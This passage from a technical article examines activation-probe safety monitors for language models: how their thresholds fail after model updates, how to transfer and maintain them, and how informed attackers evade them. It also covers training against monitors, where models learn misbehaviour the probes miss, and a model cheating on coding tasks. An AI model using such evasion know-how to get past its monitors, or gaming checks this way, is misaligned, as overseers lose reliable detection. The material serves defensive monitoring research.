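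The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations usually still contained the information.

### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

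An update can preserve the ranking of requests by score but make the threshold unsuitable. Suppose four benign requests score −2, −1, 0 and 1, three harmful ones score 0.5, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1.5. The table shows the effect of an update that adds the same amount to every score.

| Change in every score | FPR | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.92 |
| +1.2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.92 |
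| −1.2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.92 |

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how harmful and benign scores rank against each other. But if the threshold stays fixed, more or fewer scores cross it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained a linear probe on each old model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 main cases. They considered the threshold to have failed if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

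The threshold failed in 8 of 9 cases in the first phase of the study and in 3 of 9 in the second. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these 18 cases, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of them. The next table shows five of the cases, with ratios averaged over many random splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | FPR after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
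| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would raise the number of daily false alarms from about 100,000 to about 1.5 million. The failure in the fourth row is more dangerous, because the monitor missed half of the attacks it had previously caught. The study has only one case of this kind, so it can't show how common such failures are.

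The first phase consisted mostly of updates from a base model, which only continues text, to a version trained as an assistant. The second covered new releases of assistants and individual steps in their training, which are closer to the updates a running service receives. Fewer thresholds failed in the second phase, but the type of update may not be the reason, because the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases. In both second-phase cases where false alarms at least doubled, the update also changed the text that surrounds the user's message.

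Safety training may move the threshold more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on examples of safe and unsafe answers. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moved benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. They did only one training run per dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

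Duan found many large drops in AUROC, while Shire and Kim found only a few, at layers outside their 18 main cases. It is unclear why the results differ so much. The studies used different models and data, and Duan's probes read the last token while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens. A builder should be prepared for either result.

### The two-moment account

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If an update changes the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, their model predicts that an old score s becomes

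s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁ / σ₀

Suppose benign scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false-positive rate. Raising the mean by 0.5 increases the rate to 3.4%, and raising the standard deviation by 30% increases it to 3.7%. Both changes together increase it to 8.0%.

They tested this account on 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase, with predictions recorded in advance. It matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, though that figure includes many cases where little changed. Among the 22 where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the account succeeded in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only the mean to move. The account takes both of its parameters from the updated scores, so it explains changes after the fact but doesn't forecast them.

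It also suggests a check that needs no harmful examples. The builder runs stored benign prompts through the new model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate the new false-positive rate. In the first phase, this check flagged 92% of the combinations of update and layer where the threshold had failed and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 94% of the failures and clearing 89% of the rest.

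### Resetting the threshold

The simplest fix is to score stored benign prompts on the new model and use those scores to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 prompts, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. It requires the text of the prompts, because their scores on the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

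Correcting the threshold does not restore the old recall. In the Mistral case in the first row, recall was 40% before the update and 35% afterwards at the corrected threshold. The loss can be larger after fine-tuning on a few examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting a frozen probe's threshold on 100 benign prompts raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713, which is still poor. In a related test on Llama, the reset improved accuracy in eight of 12 cases and reduced it in four.

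The stored prompts must also include no harmful ones. If just 1% of the reference set were harmful, the reset threshold could catch fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The stored prompts must also resemble the benign traffic on which the builder set the original threshold. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold on prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

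Live traffic is a poor substitute for a balanced set of prompts when recomputing a probe's averages. Shire and Kim's probe first standardises each activation value, using averages from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. When they recomputed those averages from traffic that was 99% benign, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 times with equal numbers of both classes. The new averages were closer to the benign class, which made benign prompts look more harmful.

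Duan proposes a different repair, learning a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's by running unlabelled prompts through both. This restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two such maps, and both preserved AUROC. However, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one map and in about half the cases with the other, so a builder who uses such a map still has to check the threshold.

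### What this implies for class-conditional monitors

No published test appears to have measured a class-conditional monitor's false-positive rate before and after a model update. The following points are inferences from the formulas and the results for probes.

With a shared covariance, the monitor computes a linear score, so it should drift in the same way. If an update adds a vector δ to every activation, it adds wᵀδ to every score. In the earlier two-dimensional example, w is (5.56, −4.44). A shift of (0.5, 0.5) would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. A shift of (0.5, −0.5) has the same length but would raise the rate to 20%, because the classes vary least in that direction and the inverse covariance magnifies the shift.

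A one-class detector is probably even more fragile. If it covers 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions and the update moves every benign mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the typical squared distance rises by 164. This raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 30%. If the update instead increases every variance by 10%, the detector flags about 98% of benign inputs. A contrastive score would be less affected, since much of the added distance applies to both classes and cancels.

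The direct remedy is to run the original labelled examples through the new model and recompute both means and the covariance. This needs no new labels and takes little computation, although retraining a probe on the same examples also takes little computation. The threshold then has to be set again because the new scores are on a different scale.

If a builder has kept only benign prompts and re-estimates only the safe mean after a model update, the monitor's ranking could get worse. Suppose the class means are 3.33 Mahalanobis units apart, giving an AUROC of 0.99, and the model update moves both by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 4,096 dimensions, in a direction unrelated to harm. If the monitor keeps both old means, the AUROC stays at 0.99 and only the threshold is wrong. If it combines the new safe mean with the old harmful mean, the difference between them mostly reflects the model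 update, and the AUROC falls to about 0.72.

### Carrying a monitor to a different model

Recomputing the statistics requires the labelled examples, and a new model may have activations of a different length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this by describing each activation in terms of its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors.

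Suppose that in one model the activations for two anchors point at 0° and 90°, and a new prompt's activation points at 30°. The prompt's description is its angles to the two anchors, (30°, 60°). If a second model has the same arrangement rotated by 45°, the anchors point at 45° and 135° and the prompt at 75°. The angles to the anchors are still 30° and 60°, so a probe trained on the first model's angles works on the second.

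Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles. The builder moves the probe by running the anchors through the new model once, without labels. Real models don't match as neatly as those in the example, so the probe loses some accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for probes that detect unsafe responses.

| Dataset | Trained on the same model | Transferred from another model |
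|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Transfer lowers recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) more than it lowers AUROC. In a related test on BeaverTails, where the model answered a question about the safety of its own response, transfer reduced AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and recall at a 10% FPR from 82% to 61%. Transfer to model families outside the original group was unreliable, with AUROCs on BeaverTails of 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B. These two figures are noisy because the models produced few unsafe responses.

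Anchors also helped when the same model was fine-tuned. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points of AUROC, while the anchored probe lost at most 1.2. Some of this benefit may come from combining layers, since the ordinary probes each used only one. Anchored probes restricted to one layer lost 7 to 13 points. Rerunning the anchors through the fine-tuned model did not reliably help and sometimes made the drop larger.

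These tests measure how well a monitor ranks inputs, so a transferred monitor still needs a new threshold. In principle, a builder could fit class means and a covariance matrix to the angles, but Bakker and Louizos tested only trained probes. With 300 anchors, the matrix would have 45,150 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million.

### A maintenance routine

The evidence supports the following routine for a class-conditional monitor:

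1. Before deployment, test on whole datasets and whole kinds of harm that played no part in the fit. Report the worst results as well as the average.
2. Keep the text of the labelled examples used for fitting, along with separate benign and harmful prompts for testing. Restrict who can change them.
3. Before each model update goes live, run the test prompts through the new model and measure the false-positive rate and recall at the current threshold. Do the same when the prompt format changes. Quantisation carries less risk, but a quick check is still worthwhile.
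4. After fine-tuning or a new release, recompute all the class statistics from the stored examples. Then set the threshold on benign prompts that were not used in the fit.
5. Measure recall again at the new threshold. If it has fallen, try another layer or collect more examples, since moving the threshold can only trade missed attacks for false alarms.
6. Between updates, review a sample of alarms and of unflagged requests. Add confirmed harmless groups to the safe class, as with the Swahili conversations in MOOD, and give each new kind of harm its own mean.

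The benign test set should be larger than the 1,000 prompts that Shire and Kim used for a reset. At a 1% false-positive rate, 1,000 prompts produce about 10 false alarms, but chance can easily make that 4 or 17. With 10,000 prompts, the count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so it would be clear if the rate doubled.

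## Deliberate evasion

Activation monitors can fail completely against users who set out to fool them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2026) showed that attackers can make a model's activations look benign while the model still does what they want. This works against both probes and detectors of unfamiliar activations, including Mahalanobis detectors. In one test, the recall of harmfulness probes fell from 100% to 0% while 90% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others, and evading the monitor made the model worse at writing database queries, a complex task.

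### What a test result means

High recall on known attacks is weak evidence that a monitor will catch an attacker who knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls resistance to attacks made without knowledge of the defence "necessary but not sufficient". Ordinary tests measure average behaviour, but an attacker searches for the worst case instead of choosing inputs at random. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

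A robustness figure therefore needs three facts beside it:

- **Knowledge:** does the attacker know only that a monitor exists, or also its means, covariances and threshold?
- **Access:** can the attacker only send prompts, or also see the monitor's decisions or run a copy of the model?
- **Budget:** how many attempts and how much computation can the attacker afford?

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender a small secret, as in cryptography, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The stored means of a class-statistics monitor are a poor secret by this standard, at least on an open-weight model, because anyone with similar labelled examples can compute nearly the same means.

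Attackers who know about a monitor can evade it much more often. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack in two fixed sets, but only 65% of attacks designed with knowledge of the probe. In another of the paper's tests, the probe stopped every attack but also flagged every benign prompt, so its perfect recall did not show that it could tell the two apart.

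Attacks with the same success rate can also require very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion increased this computation 20-fold for the most computationally demanding of three attack methods, but only 2.8-fold for the least demanding. An attacker can choose the least demanding method, so a defence that increases the computation needed for only one method may achieve little. The paper also cites a study of 12 defences originally reported to have near-zero failure rates. Attacks designed for those defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

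### Are activations harder to fool than text?

An early comparison, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), found that activation monitors withstood attack better than text classifiers at every level of access tested. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, and it recommended using them together.

Later results support this only in part. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) compared two guard models with a trained probe on Qwen2.5-7B. It also tested its own monitor, which depends on a secret key. The model is fine-tuned so that its activations point in a secret random direction when it writes something harmful, and the monitor measures how closely each response matches that direction.

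The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate, for one family of attacks. The informed attacker knew how the monitors worked and had unlimited computation, but did not know the key and could not query the deployed monitor.

| Monitor | Input | Missed, uninformed attacker | Missed, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
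| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Trained probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Secret-key monitor | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than the guards against the uninformed attacker and worse against the informed one. The comparison is slightly uneven because the attacker had a closer approximation of the probe than of Llama Guard. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that activation monitors are more robust at every level of attacker access.

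The 37% overstates the benefit of the secret key. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack instead, which the secret-key monitor missed 68% of the time. When the monitors are compared on the worse figure in each row, the secret-key monitor still does best, but by 20 percentage points instead of 42. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark by 2.2 points.

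Some monitors lose their advantage even when no opponent knows about them. Mishra and colleagues found that every activation monitor they tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompts. On reworded prompts, the class-mean monitor Latent Guard's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the model.

Anthropic applies the same caution to its own research on probes, writing that best practice is to test the monitor against attackers who adapt to it before trusting the results.

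### Representation Trajectory Verification

The most encouraging result for a Mahalanobis monitor comes from Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*. Their monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reduces each prompt to 15 numbers before computing any distance:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, it takes the difference between the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Earlier research linked this "refusal direction" to whether a model refuses a request.
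2. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers.
3. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to the harmless mean and to the harmful mean, with a separate shrunk covariance for each class.
4. It raises an alarm if the smaller distance exceeds the threshold.

RTV flags prompts that fit neither class. It doesn't flag a plainly worded harmful request, because that request fits the harmful class. RTV relies on the model to refuse such requests, so it can't replace a monitor that separates harmful requests from safe ones.

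RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 jailbreak prompts. It caught all of them at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate, but the test had only 200 ordinary prompts, so 1% is two prompts. Derya and Sunar had built the jailbreak prompts to defeat JBShield, an earlier activation monitor, and designed RTV after studying the activations those prompts produced. The AUROC therefore measures how well RTV detects a known attack by an attacker who did not know about RTV.

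In a second test, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and of RTV, including RTV's means, covariances and threshold, and could use up to 600 search steps per prompt. The strongest attack succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. It used an average of 515 steps, 13 times as many as the original attack on JBShield.

Derya and Sunar expected RTV to be robust because the attacker's two aims conflict. A jailbreak has to disturb the model's refusal signal, but to avoid an alarm, it must keep that signal looking normal at three layers and five tokens at once. Consistent with this, the attacks overcame the model's refusal about 95% of the time, but few also passed the monitor. Those that did seemed to involve requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts.

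The 13-fold increase in computation depends partly on the researchers' 600-step limit, because most failed attempts ran until they reached it. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times the original computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) argues that a defence is valuable if it dramatically increases the computation an attacker needs. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that a system is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A 13-fold increase therefore matters only if the attacker doesn't have enough computing power for it.

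An attacker may not need to tailor prompts to RTV to evade it. RTV caught only 58% and 72% of prompts, at its 5% setting, from two other published families of jailbreaks that were made without knowledge of it. The model may have refused some of the prompts that RTV missed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 7%, but they suggest that the informed test did not expose RTV's weakest point.

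The evaluation also covers only one model and a few attacks designed by RTV's inventors. JBShield reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, but Derya and Sunar later reached 53% against it. Another team may likewise find attacks that succeed more often against RTV, and Derya and Sunar leave open how well it would withstand attackers with deeper access to the model.

### Weighing the defences

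Combining monitors helps if an attack that passes one is likely to trigger another, as with the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined. But an attacker who knows both monitors will look for attacks that both miss. The second monitor should therefore measure something quite different from the first, as functional attribution does, and the builder should test the combination against an attacker who knows every part of it.

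RTV's results support checking a pattern across layers. But each layer builds on the previous ones, so checking several layers gives less protection than several independent monitors would.

Limits on repeated attempts are useful when each failure raises an alarm. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 7% of attempts, the monitor flags the rest, and attempts are independent. Over 50 attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account at the third alarm lowers that chance to about 20%, and suspending it at the first lowers it to 7%. Testing an account's unflagged prompts as a batch can add weaker evidence. These limits do little against someone who opens many accounts or who prepares attacks on a private copy of an open-weight model, where the provider sees none of the failures.

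Retraining a monitor on discovered failures is as simple as adding a new kind of harm to the class statistics, but new data can't fix a poor design. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with five amounts of data, and attacks designed for each version still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time. Each retrained monitor needs a new test with an informed attacker, because the old attacks are part of its training data.

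### When training rewards a low score

An outside user can change the prompt but not the model's weights. Training changes the weights, so it can alter the activations the monitor relies on. If the developer rewards a low monitor score, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to behave badly in a way that the monitor misses. The second outcome can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever lowers the score.

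Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire measured this effect in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained two models to give fewer harmful answers, using a harmfulness probe as part of the training signal. When training could directly adjust the activations that the probe scored, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model, the AUROC was 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

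A newly fitted probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after the first 50 updates, so the models still represented harmfulness, but in a different way. When the researchers used the original probe's score only to reward or penalise the generated text, that probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Both tests used existing answers that the trained models had not written, so they do not show that a monitor would catch new kinds of harmful answers that the models had learned to write.

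In one experiment on an image model, they made the class means for land and water backgrounds equal at one layer. A newly fitted linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98 because the class covariances still differed. A Gaussian monitor with a separate covariance for each class could detect this difference, but one with a shared covariance would miss it.

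### Keeping some monitors out of training

Developers often keep the monitors they use for oversight out of training, because a low score is no longer independent evidence of good behaviour if training has rewarded it.

This separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same thing could happen to an activation monitor. Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the problem. If 8% of samples were affected, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 0.02%.

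A monitor can get worse even if it isn't used in training. Aether Research, an AI safety group, trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when one monitor rated its output as suspicious. Training against a probe made monitors that read the text worse at separating cheating from honest work, and training against weak text monitors made the probes worse. The probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so the cause was a change in what the trained model wrote, not in its activations. Training against a strong text monitor improved most of the other monitors. The experiments used one model and one kind of task, and the error bars were wide, so the details may not hold elsewhere.

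*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training against monitors, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Fel and colleagues also favour using it carefully, since their method greatly reduced harmful answers and cheating. A developer can train against one monitor and hold back another, checking the second several times during the run and stopping if it starts to fail. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the held-back monitor gives a good score has started training against that one too.
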